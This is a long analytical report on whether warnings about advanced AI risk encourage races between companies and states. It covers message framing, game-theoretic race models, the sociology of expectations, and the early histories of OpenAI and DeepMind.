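# Communicating AI Risk Without Encouraging a Race: Framing Choices and Their Side Effects

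## Why a warning about AI can speed AI up

Researchers, executives and campaigners have warned for more than a decade that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people at nearly all of them. People might lose control of such systems, or a company or state that kept control might use them to dominate everyone else. The people giving these warnings mostly want restraint, in the form of more safety research, stricter rules or a slower pace. But calling a technology dangerous on this scale also implies that it will be enormously powerful, and listeners can act on that forecast while ignoring the warning. They may found a company, invest in one, or press their government to build the technology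 before another country does. People disagree about how often this has happened and whether different wording would have prevented it.

Communication researchers call the choice of what to stress *framing*. The usual definition comes from a 1993 paper by Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication. As *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) restates it, a communicator selects some aspects of a perceived reality and makes them more salient, which shapes how an audience defines a problem, interprets events and judges what to do. Framing need not involve falsehood. Suppose a new AI system finds software flaws faster than human experts do. One speaker calls this a hazard for hospitals, and another calls it an asset the country must have first. Both report the same fact, but they bring different remedies to mind. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of metaphors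 for AI, claims that such choices can strongly affect how developers first take a technology forward, which policies governments consider and how well the law works.

*Race dynamics* occur when each developer or state goes faster, or takes less care, because it expects a rival to get ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the mere possibility that the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world could set off such a race, and that the competitors may then cut back on safety practices and regulation. A *race narrative* is the public story that companies or countries are competing to build advanced AI and that one of them will win. One can exist without the other. Rendall and his co-authors find the narrative well established in the United States, where in 2024 a commission that advises Congress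 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, gave a short account of how a warning can turn into a spur. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose $30 million grant to the AI developer OpenAI was among the topics of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky* interview. He imagines a speaker who wants a friend to care about the risks of AI:

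1. The speaker has two points to get across: (a) AI could become extremely powerful within their lifetimes, and (b) building it too hastily could be dangerous.
2. The friend will not care about (b) without accepting some version of (a), so the speaker starts with (a).
3. Point (a) is easier to understand than (b), so the friend comes away convinced of (a) and not, or not yet, of (b).
4. The friend decides that people or countries he likes must be the first to build powerful AI, and goes off to help them do it as fast as possible.

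Step 2 looks hard to avoid, since people don't worry much about losing control of a trivial technology. Step 3 is a guess about psychology, but a plausible one, because explaining why a machine's makers might be unable to control it takes much longer than saying that it could outthink people. Step 4 is the weakest step because it does not follow from (a) alone. The friend must also believe that somebody will build the technology whatever he does, and that it matters a great deal who builds it. Karnofsky doesn't state these beliefs, perhaps because so many listeners already hold them from business or politics. A listener who doesn't hold them might respond to (a) only with awe, or not react at all.

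Karnofsky says that the friend has chosen the *competition frame* over the *caution frame*, two terms he introduced in an earlier essay on his blog Cold Takes, *How to make the best of the most important century?* In the competition frame, the main concern is who builds powerful AI first, because the leading countries and organisations will make the key decisions about it. People who take this view may want more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or faster progress at companies whose leaders they trust. In the caution frame, the main concern is avoiding a rush that leaves everyone worse off, whether because AI systems form dangerous goals of their own or because people grab power and lock in their own values. This suggests almost the opposite actions: building trust between the major powers, discouraging governments and investors from funding AI research heavily, and working towards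 common standards and monitoring.

So an action that looks important in one frame often looks harmful in the other. Karnofsky admits that the division is simplified and that he finds both frames somewhat compelling. He fears that people will overrate the competition frame by default.

He therefore lists messages to avoid, or at least not to use alone. He has mixed feelings about messages that stress in general terms how important powerful AI is and how soon it may come. (His own earlier series, which argued that this could be the most important century in human history, is close to this kind of message, and he added a footnote explaining why he wrote it anyway.) He is equally wary of messages that call AI dangerous without much effort to explain how, or that focus on the risks that are easiest to understand. "Dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important", so these warnings can also lead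 listeners to step 4.

A vague warning can also speed up AI without exciting anyone's ambition, because people who have a poor idea of what the danger is may decide too early that it has passed. Someone who was worried about crude misbehaviour, for example, may see the next generation of systems behave politely and conclude that developers can now go at full speed, even if the developers haven't solved the problem.

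As evidence, Karnofsky writes that he has seen something like his story happen in several significant instances, though he says he should not give specific examples. He is a well-placed observer, but nobody outside can check his account. He worries most about people in and around governments, especially in national security, whose reaction he sums up as "If AI is dangerous, we've gotta build it first".

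Karnofsky disagrees with the argument that efforts to raise awareness have so far done more harm than good by increasing investment in AI. He asks people to keep talking with those they know until their listeners can defend a reasonable position in a detailed exchange, and to focus on messages such as the danger that AI poses to the people who build it. This approach is demanding, and it suits a conversation between friends much better than a newspaper article, where the writer cannot check that the reader has reached point (b).

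### Who is listening

Karnofsky's speaker has one listener, but a scientist who signs an open letter or testifies to a parliament has many, and they can respond in very different ways. Members of the public can support or oppose rules, but few could build an AI system. Officials can regulate the technology, fund it, or do both. Investors can move money within weeks. Engineers can choose to work on safety, work on making systems more capable, or stay out of the field. Foreign governments can take the warning as advice or as a sign of what a rival expects to have soon.

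A warning about AI can reach people it wasn't meant for, and they may take it differently. If someone says that AI "may be the most powerful technology ever made," a voter can hear a reason for law, an investor a forecast of returns, and an engineer a description of the most interesting job in the world. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, describes debates over the technology as contests in which each frame resonates with some actors more than others, and people dispute the legitimacy of both the frames and those who advance them. Karnofsky touches on the same difficulty when he lists the reactions he thinks fitting, which are delight at the thought that AI could be a billion-dollar company and something closer to nausea at the thought that this could be the most important century. The same facts about AI support both thoughts.

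Rendall and his co-authors expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think this complacency may lead states to underestimate the risk of AI escaping control, but may also make a preventive war against a rival's AI programme less likely. If they are right, convincing officials to take superintelligence seriously may make them more alert to that risk but also make such a war more likely.

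A survey of average opinion could make a warning look successful even if it sped AI up, because some listeners have much more power over AI development than others. For example, the warning might make 999 of 1,000 listeners more cautious but lead the last one, who has the money or skill, to start an AI company.

### Stone's study of political speech

Karnofsky could not describe the cases he reasoned from, but Daniel Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, tried to find the pattern in public speech. Stone is a Cambridge researcher who also runs Diffusion.Au, a consultancy that advises governments, campaign groups and technology companies. In a talk at Cambridge in August 2024, he reported on a sample of about 300,000 words from the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, much of it from committee hearings, together with the public's social media responses.

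In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) looked for metaphors using a list of 49 frames. To build the list, he sorted 685 metaphors from MetaNet, a database of English metaphors with entries such as "argument is war", by theme, then checked the themes against 82 published studies of metaphor in politics. Some frames are nested inside others; *race*, for instance, is a kind of *journey*. Each frame comes with assumptions about who is acting, what the goal is and what could go wrong. Race, journey, war and building accounted for nearly all the metaphors in the sample, though the groups of speakers differed in which frames they favoured.

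| Speakers | Frames that Stone found prominent |
|---|---|
| Political leaders | building, journey, war |
| Legislators | war, journey, machine |
| Advocates and academics | war, journey, ecosystem, building and many others |
| Civil servants | journey |
| Technology companies | race |
| The public | war, mythical, machine, transaction |

A speaker who uses the race frame takes for granted that there is a prize, that the prize is good and that the race has already begun. He can still talk about safety, but in the role of a rule of the race: something that keeps the runners honest and makes the winner legitimate. Whether anyone should be running drops out of view. Stone's example is Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who asked American senators for testing at regular "checkpoints" while companies race to be first. That was a plea for safety, and it accepted the race as given.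 (Stone credits the point that talk of a race puts speed ahead of safety to a paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.)

The war frame, by contrast, needs an enemy bad enough to justify a war and some idea of what victory would be. Stone finds that advocates supply neither. Some name Mark Zuckerberg or Sam Altman as the enemy, some name large companies in general, and others name AI itself. He argues that most people distrust these candidates but don't think them evil enough to justify a war, so they keep looking until they settle on a foreign state, probably China. The industry's offer to act as the nation's champion then sounds sensible. On this reading, the advocates' warnings increase public support for the companies.

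This is the reversal Karnofsky described, with the missing belief about a rival filled in. Stone's data do not establish this explanation, though it is attractive. He coded which groups use which frames, but this cannot show that one group's speech changed another group's mind. His results are a slightly poor fit for the explanation. If advocates were driving the public into the industry's way of thinking, we would expect race to be among the public's favourite frames, but it is not on his list for them. People who comment on hearings on social media are also an unusual sample of the public.

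The reliability of Stone's coding is also uncertain. His 2026 paper presents the typology without the results from the corpus, and it lists agreement between coders as something still to be assessed. Diffusion.Au's *Narrative Frames*, a web page that offers the method to clients, gives more exact figures: 862 coded fragments from 248,293 words, and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 on the 22 primary frames. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far coders agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no agreement beyond chance. By a common rule of thumb, researchers want 0.8 and treat about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The figure also covers only the primary frames. Race is a subdivision of journey, so we can't tell from it how reliably the coders distinguished companies' race talk from civil servants' journey talk, and much of Stone's interpretation depends on that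 distinction. His study is useful for describing how different groups talk, but it offers only a hypothesis that warnings backfire, and Stone sells advice on framing.

### The world without the warning

Suppose a well-known scientist testifies about the dangers of AI, and investment in AI doubles over the next year. The effect of the testimony is the difference between actual investment and what investment would have been without the testimony. Nobody can observe the second amount, so every claim that a warning sped AI up or slowed it down includes a guess about it.

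It is especially hard to guess how much investment in AI would have happened without the warnings, because improvements in AI systems encourage both. When the systems improve, more people grow alarmed and more people see a chance to profit, so warnings and investment would rise together even if neither influenced the other. Investment might even have grown faster without the warnings. Anyone who claims that raising awareness has done *net* harm also needs to estimate how much safety research and regulation would not exist without it.

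Timing is the simplest of several kinds of evidence on whether warnings encourage a race. If talk of a race follows a wave of warnings, the warnings may have contributed to it. *RheFrameDetect* (2021) presents software that finds passages describing AI as a competition, which researchers can use to track whether governments and companies are becoming more competitive or more cooperative. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) records a shift toward talk of a race. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, implored a friendly audience to regulate AI. At a hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz and many other lawmakers treated beating China as a top priority, and Altman's position had also changed.

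The order of events is consistent with the warnings of 2023 having helped produce the race talk of 2025, but it is equally consistent with another explanation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on its writer's research with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, traces how technology companies used the story of a race with China to win export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. If that is the main cause, Washington might well have adopted the race narrative even if no one had ever warned about superintelligence. Both explanations could be true, since officials who had already heard how powerful AI would be may have been easier for companies to persuade.

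Claire Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* uses case studies to argue that narratives are central drivers of AI law across borders. Case studies can show that officials told a certain story and then adopted a certain measure, but it is harder to establish from them that officials would have acted differently if they had told a different story.

Testimony from participants can provide direct evidence of motive, which investment graphs cannot. For example, a founder might say that he started his company because a book on the dangers of AI convinced him that the technology was coming. But people sometimes misremember their reasons, and they prefer flattering ones. Somebody else might also have founded much the same company a year later, in which case the book changed who built the technology but hardly affected when it was built.

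Experiments can show, within limits, how people would have reacted without a given message. In a *message test*, researchers show different messages to different people, ideally at random, and compare their reactions. The *treatment effect* is the difference in an outcome between people who saw a message and comparable people who did not. Stone describes an experiment in which about 500 people read reports of crime in a town. The reports gave the same statistics, but some described crime as a beast and others as a virus. Readers of the beast version leaned towards police and prisons, while readers of the virus version leaned towards education and economic reform. Since only the metaphor varied, it caused the difference in responses.

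A comparable test with AI messages can show that a framing persuades people. With the right questions, it can also show whether the framing wins support for a safety policy. These are separate effects, since a person may come to believe that AI is dangerous and want their country to build it first. A survey of ordinary adults cannot show whether a framing changes how fast anyone builds AI, because the people who set the pace are few and seldom answer surveys.

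That leaves comparison with other technologies that people gave similar warnings about, or with other countries that heard the same warnings about AI. For example, Rendall and his co-authors judge that China is not racing to superintelligence, though Chinese officials have presumably had access to much the same warnings as American ones. If that is right, hearing that AI will be powerful and dangerous is not enough by itself to start a state racing. But China is only one country, and it differs from the United States in its supply of advanced chips, its capital markets and its politics, as well as in how its leaders hear a warning.

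## How beliefs about the prize, the rival and the danger change a race

A warning about AI can change beliefs about how much the winner of a race would gain, how close the nearest rival is, and how likely the technology is to end in disaster. In real politics these beliefs tend to change together, so it is hard to tell which one made a government or a company hurry. A mathematical model lets us change one belief while holding the others fixed. Later writers on AI races often start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

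### A race in which precautions cost speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

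A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Let Δ be the lead, which is the leader's capability minus the follower's, and suppose the leader has picked a safety level s. The follower has two options:

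1. It can stay behind. The leader's AI then works with probability s, so the follower expects s(1 − e).
2. It can undercut the leader. To win, it must make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, at a level just below s − Δ. It then expects about s − Δ.

Staying behind is at least as good if s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula for the top team.

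Strictly, Δ/e is the leader's safety in the safest *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Less safe equilibria also exist, because a follower that is sure to lose has nothing at stake in its choice of s, and if it happens to be reckless, the leader has to be less careful too. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) removes this ambiguity with a more general model in which the follower always has some chance of winning. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e and the follower's approaches (1 − e)Δ/e. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.25, for example, these are 0.8 and 0.6. The gap between them equals the leader's head start, Δ, so the leader would lose if it took any more care.

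### Messages as numbers

If a message changes what both teams believe about Δ or e, it changes how careful the leader can afford to be.

| What both teams believe | Lead Δ | Enmity e | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| "Their victory would be ruinous" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| "They are catching up" | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |
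| Both of these messages | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| "Their safe success would be nearly as good as ours" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The table shows how a message can triple the risk without arguing against safety, though the numbers are arbitrary and the percentages aren't forecasts. Doubling the enmity raises the risk as much as halving the lead, because only the ratio of the two matters.

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity (e) depends on how much power the technology gives the winner, as well as on old grudges. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners over a new fighter jet, since coming second would do them little harm. So a speaker who convinces people that AI will be enormously powerful can raise e without mentioning a rival. AI's enormous power was the first of the two points that Karnofsky's speaker was trying to get across.

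The formula also supports the competition frame in one way. If the leader in our example extends its lead from 0.2 to 0.25, it can choose complete safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who urged the United States in 2024 to compete fiercely, reasoned similarly. Rendall and colleagues report that he thought a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" part of it to get safety right.

Capabilities are fixed in the model, so it can't show how a rival responds when the leader tries to pull away. Two of Rendall's co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which a wider lead lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related study of states racing for risky technologies, finds that if the competitors are only moderately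 adversarial, a laggard holds back until it has caught up. So a lead does less for safety if pursuing it makes the other side more hostile.

### Belief in the prize without belief in the danger

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that every team knows the true odds of disaster. Karnofsky worried about listeners who don't. The following extension is this report's own illustration and isn't in the paper. Suppose the true probability of disaster remains 1 − s, but both teams believe it is d(1 − s), with d between 0 and 1. At d = 1 they know the truth, and at d = 0.5 they think a disaster is half as likely as it is.

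A follower that stays behind now expects (1 − e)(1 − d(1 − s)), and one that undercuts expects 1 − d(1 − s + Δ). Staying behind is at least as good if

s ≤ Δ/e − (1 − d)/d.

However, the leader's safety never falls below Δ, because at that level even a follower that takes no precautions can't get ahead. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.25, the true risk is 20% if the teams know the odds, 45% at d = 0.8 and 80% at d = 0.5. A fairly small error about the danger more than doubles the risk, because a follower that thinks recklessness carries little danger is more tempted to take fewer precautions than the leader.

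To compare a warning that people understand fully with one they half understand, suppose listeners begin with e = 0.25 and d = 0.8.

| | They underrate the danger (d = 0.8) | They know the danger (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's win would be a modest loss (e = 0.25) | 45% | 20% |
| A rival's win would be ruinous (e = 0.5) | 80% | 60% |

A speaker who conveys only the danger lowers the risk from 45% to 20%, while one who conveys only the size of the prize raises it to 80%, as in Karnofsky's story. If listeners take in both points, the risk still rises from 45% to 60%, because the bigger prize outweighs the better understanding of the danger. But if listeners start at d = 0.5, the risk is already 80%, and the same complete warning would lower it to 60%.

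So belief in the danger helps in this model whatever the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove a similar result in their own model, where safety rises or stays the same as a disaster becomes worse for the competitors.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In his model, two players choose when to deploy AGI. The winner takes nearly everything, but both players suffer the same catastrophe if the AI goes wrong. Each player compares the value of going first with the value of going second. The catastrophe counts equally on both sides, so its size doesn't affect the decision. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because deployment brings an expected loss in more cases and the players still go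 ahead. He expects that even "warning shots", disasters that don't threaten human survival, would not deter them.

The models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about what a player achieves by holding back. In the Oxford model, the follower can win only by being more reckless than the leader, so undercutting the leader on safety makes a disaster more likely. In Tan's model, waiting gives a player no protection, because the rival deploys instead and a failure ruins both. A listener who thinks as Tan's players do could be terrified of AI and still see no reason to slow down. A warning would restrain such a listener only if it showed that holding back lowers the danger, which is harder than showing that the danger is large.

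The timing of a warning may also matter. Tan contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which two players decide whether to start racing. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's players are already racing, and each assumes the other will accelerate. If each model is accurate for its own case, a belief that AGI is dangerous could prevent a race but might do little to stop one already under way.

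### News about the rival

Some messages about AI report how far a competitor has got without making any claim about the prize or the danger. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that such information can be harmful. They compared races in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Their model gives each team a random capability between 0 and a ceiling μ, and when μ is high, skill counts for more than risk-taking.

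The risk of disaster was always lowest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give a risk of 0% in that case, 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if all capabilities are public. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the figures are 50%, 78% and 67%, so between less hostile teams, publishing capabilities can be safer than keeping them secret.

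Public information about teams' capabilities is dangerous when it reveals a close race. If teams know only their own capabilities, those that know they are weak take the risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. As μ rises, the chance of a weak team winning falls faster than the chance of a close race.

The authors thought AI research in 2013 was close to complete ignorance, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. A credible announcement that somebody has found the right approach would end that ignorance, whatever the speaker's purpose.

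Emery-Xu and colleagues qualify this finding by adding luck. In the Oxford model, the team with the higher score wins for certain, however small the margin. In theirs, the chance that team 1 wins depends on its margin k₁ − k₂ and on a number m, which they call decisiveness:

P(team 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

A margin of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 2 and about 65% if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the chance approaches 100%, which is the Oxford case. In the plotted case (μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9), public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. In less decisive races, public information is safer because a team that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble.

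A state that expects rapid, predictable progress in AI will probably think that a small lead decides the race, and so will cut more corners to gain one. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that giving in to hype about such progress may add needless risk if the hype is unfounded. Their example was excitement about human-level AI, which they contrasted with experts' belief that it was decades away, but Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade. Even a well-founded statement that AGI is close could make a race more reckless in the same way.

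The paper illustrates the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up a race they seemed to be losing. The US Air Force already estimated privately that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Nobody could check the claim, and the United States built faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Anyone could verify the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957. It showed that the race was close, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

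These cases fit the model, but the authors chose them to illustrate it, one for each combination of secrecy and closeness. The missile case is also mainly about how fast a country built weapons. It gives much less evidence about which precautions the country dropped, which is what the model is supposed to explain.

Experiments can test part of the mechanism more directly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives its main result in its title. In a similar game, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose in each round between a safe step worth 1 unit of progress and an unsafe one worth 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and ends at an unpredictable point after that. The company in front wins a prize but may then lose everything, with a risk that depends on how often it chose the unsafe step. A company that finishes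 behind never faces that risk, however many unsafe steps it took. These games therefore show how readily people risk their own winnings when they are behind, but they don't test whether people would risk everyone else's lives.

### Is it an arms race at all?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, argues that people are too quick to assume that AI has the payoffs of an arms race. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) she compares simple two-player games. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If only one player builds, it takes 10 units from the other. She then adds a chance that building by either player destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10 units. The table gives your payoff.

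| Chance of destruction | Both build | Only you build | Only they build | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (arms race) | −1 | 9 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% ("suicide race") | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

In the first row, you do better to build whether or not the other player does, although you would both be better off if neither did. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. In the middle row, it is best to copy the other player. In the last row, you do better not to build, whatever the other player does. If Grace's other numbers stay the same, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a 45% chance of destruction, and building becomes a mistake in every case at 90%. She stresses that the numbers are made up. She wants to show that a rival's decision to build doesn't settle whether you should.

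The thresholds depend heavily on how bad doom would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a blog post that builds on Grace's work, finds that if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of doom passes 10%. Several heads of AI companies have publicly put the risk at about 10% or higher. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

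Grace brought the argument to a wider audience in May 2023 with "AI Is Not an Arms Race", an essay for TIME. She wrote that somebody can win a classic arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Someone who sprints because he thinks he can do it more carefully than a rival may drown everybody, himself included. She also thought that talk of an arms race strengthens a story that researchers and investors rely on to pursue their own interests.

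Leaders may believe they are in an arms race, and act on that belief, whatever the true payoffs are. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies Tan's idea of a suicide region to Washington and Beijing, saying that both understand the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In the Oxford model, this attitude corresponds to an enmity of 1 or more, which reduces the leading team's safety to Δ.

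Aschenbrenner's version of the reply is the most awkward for people who give warnings. As the blog post quotes him, if both governments take superintelligence seriously enough to worry about safety, they will also see that economic and military predominance is at stake. If he is right, d and e rise together, and anyone who warns governments about the danger also draws their attention to the prize.

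In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace separates whether people are racing, which she doesn't deny, from whether racing is in their interest. Cities may be rushing to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that the others will get the treasure first, but their rush doesn't show whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The distinction matters because people use the incentive to race as an excuse for imposing risks on others and as a reason not to seek an agreement.

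But the reply has some force even on Grace's own numbers. At a 50% chance of destruction, you gain 1 by holding back if the other side does too, and lose 4 if it builds. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if you are more than 80% sure that the other side will do the same. So a race narrative that lowers this confidence from 85% to 75% can produce a race without changing anyone's view of the prize or the danger. The blog post is correct that a worse fate for the loser never turns its game back into a prisoner's dilemma, but a worse fate does raise the confidence each side needs before it will hold back. Correcting people's beliefs about the danger may therefore achieve little unless each side can also check what the other is doing.

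### What the models leave out

None of these models predicts when AGI will arrive. The Oxford model shows how many precautions the winner skips, and a message that raises the risk in it may not make AGI arrive sooner. In reality, "they are catching up" might also attract new money, which would speed up development even if every team kept its precautions. To estimate that effect, we would need to know how investors and governments respond to warnings, which e and Δ don't capture.

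The models also treat each competitor as a single actor. Grace notes in TIME that it may hardly matter to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, while it matters a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. A company's enmity is then that of the people who make its decisions, so a message that calms the public might not reduce it.

In the simple versions, the competitors also share the same beliefs. Real competitors often interpret the same events differently, and *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. Real competitors can also talk to each other and make agreements, which the Oxford model leaves out of its calculations. The Oxford paper adds that secrecy, which its results sometimes favour, can hinder the trust that agreements need.

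Perhaps the most important omission for anyone who gives warnings is how competitors come to enter the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model takes entry as given, although most states have never tried to build nuclear weapons. A warning can bring in a new competitor. In our first example, the leader was 0.2 ahead and the risk was 20%. If a warning leads a listener to found a third team, and its capability falls halfway between the other two, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 60%, even if he founded the team for the sake of safety.

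## When warnings attract founders, researchers and investors

In the last example, a listener took a warning seriously and founded a third team. Sam Altman says something similar really happened. On 3 February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky is a self-taught AI researcher who has argued for two decades that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Altman's reasons, as reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, were that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

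Yudkowsky did not want this. According to a reposted article, *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), he said he cried alone late at night after OpenAI was created. Altman had suggested in a post that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, which the article says could be read as trolling. Smoking Robot also reads the post as a counterattack, because two months earlier Yudkowsky had more or less blamed Altman and his peers for humanity's coming demise.

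So Altman had a reason to exaggerate. He also did not witness everything he described, since he co-founded OpenAI but had no part in setting up DeepMind. And none of his three reasons supports ranking Yudkowsky above the engineers who made the systems work, as he does with "more than anyone else". But we can check his narrower claims against other accounts. For each company, we can ask whether the people giving warnings supplied an idea, an introduction, a motive or money, and how easily the founders could have found it elsewhere.

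### How a forecast becomes an obligation

The *sociology of expectations* is the study of how statements about a technology's future affect its development. Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar, set out the central mechanism in his 1993 book *Promising Technology*. In outline:

1. Somebody claims that a technology will be able to do something important.
2. Funders, firms and researchers accept the claim and put it on their agendas.
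3. The promise turns into a requirement. Researchers now have to deliver what they promised, and firms that ignore it fear being left behind.
4. The resulting money and work make the technology more likely, which seems to confirm the original claim.

In a 2006 review of research on expectations about technology, Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente describe expectations as *performative*, meaning that stating them helps to bring about changes, for instance by attracting investment or coordinating people who have never met. The standard example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chipmakers planned their products around it because each expected its competitors to keep up.

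A warning can start the same cycle, since anyone who believes that AI could kill everyone by 2040 has accepted step 1. It can then create two requirements at step 3: somebody must make the technology safe and, for people who think AI is coming anyway, somebody responsible must build it. The second may feel more pressing than an ordinary business opportunity, because letting a reckless rival create superintelligence is much worse than missing a profitable market.

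Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, call doomsday scenarios "highly performative" and compare them to hype. They write that alarmist claims by figures such as Altman and Elon Musk win attention, political power and venture capital. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI skews many other debates about AI. James O'Sullivan, a digital humanities lecturer at University College Cork, goes furthest in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, arguing that the future narrows to match the prediction because the prediction "commanded resources", not because it was accurate.

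These writers say little about how much money the warnings brought in. Bareis and his colleagues studied the arguments in academic papers, not investors' decisions. O'Sullivan's version is also hard to reconcile with his own observation that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since at least the middle of the twentieth century. Those promises attracted money too, but it dried up because the programs didn't work well enough. A forecast can get a technology a chance without making it succeed. The theory explains how a warning could attract founders and capital, but finding out whether one did requires studying the histories of particular companies.

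### DeepMind's first investor

*Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk that the AI researcher Shane Legg gave at Birkbeck College in London on Halloween 2009. His last slide set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Legg assumed that by then powerful desktop computers would be common, and researchers would have strong learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would therefore be working on brain-like AGI, and some would get access to supercomputers. But nobody would have a practical theory of how to make such an AI friendly to humans.

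Wood considered two responses. Researchers could move from AGI to safety, which he thought would be very hard to arrange, or everyone could hope that AGI would take longer, which he thought reckless. He did not suggest building AGI first, but a commenter came closer to that idea, saying that people could probably create friendly AI only once they understood AGI. The following year, Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

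Legg was both the person giving the warning and a founder, so it makes little sense to ask whether the warning gave him the idea. The research that made him think AGI was feasible also made him think it was dangerous. He might have started a company without ever mentioning the danger.

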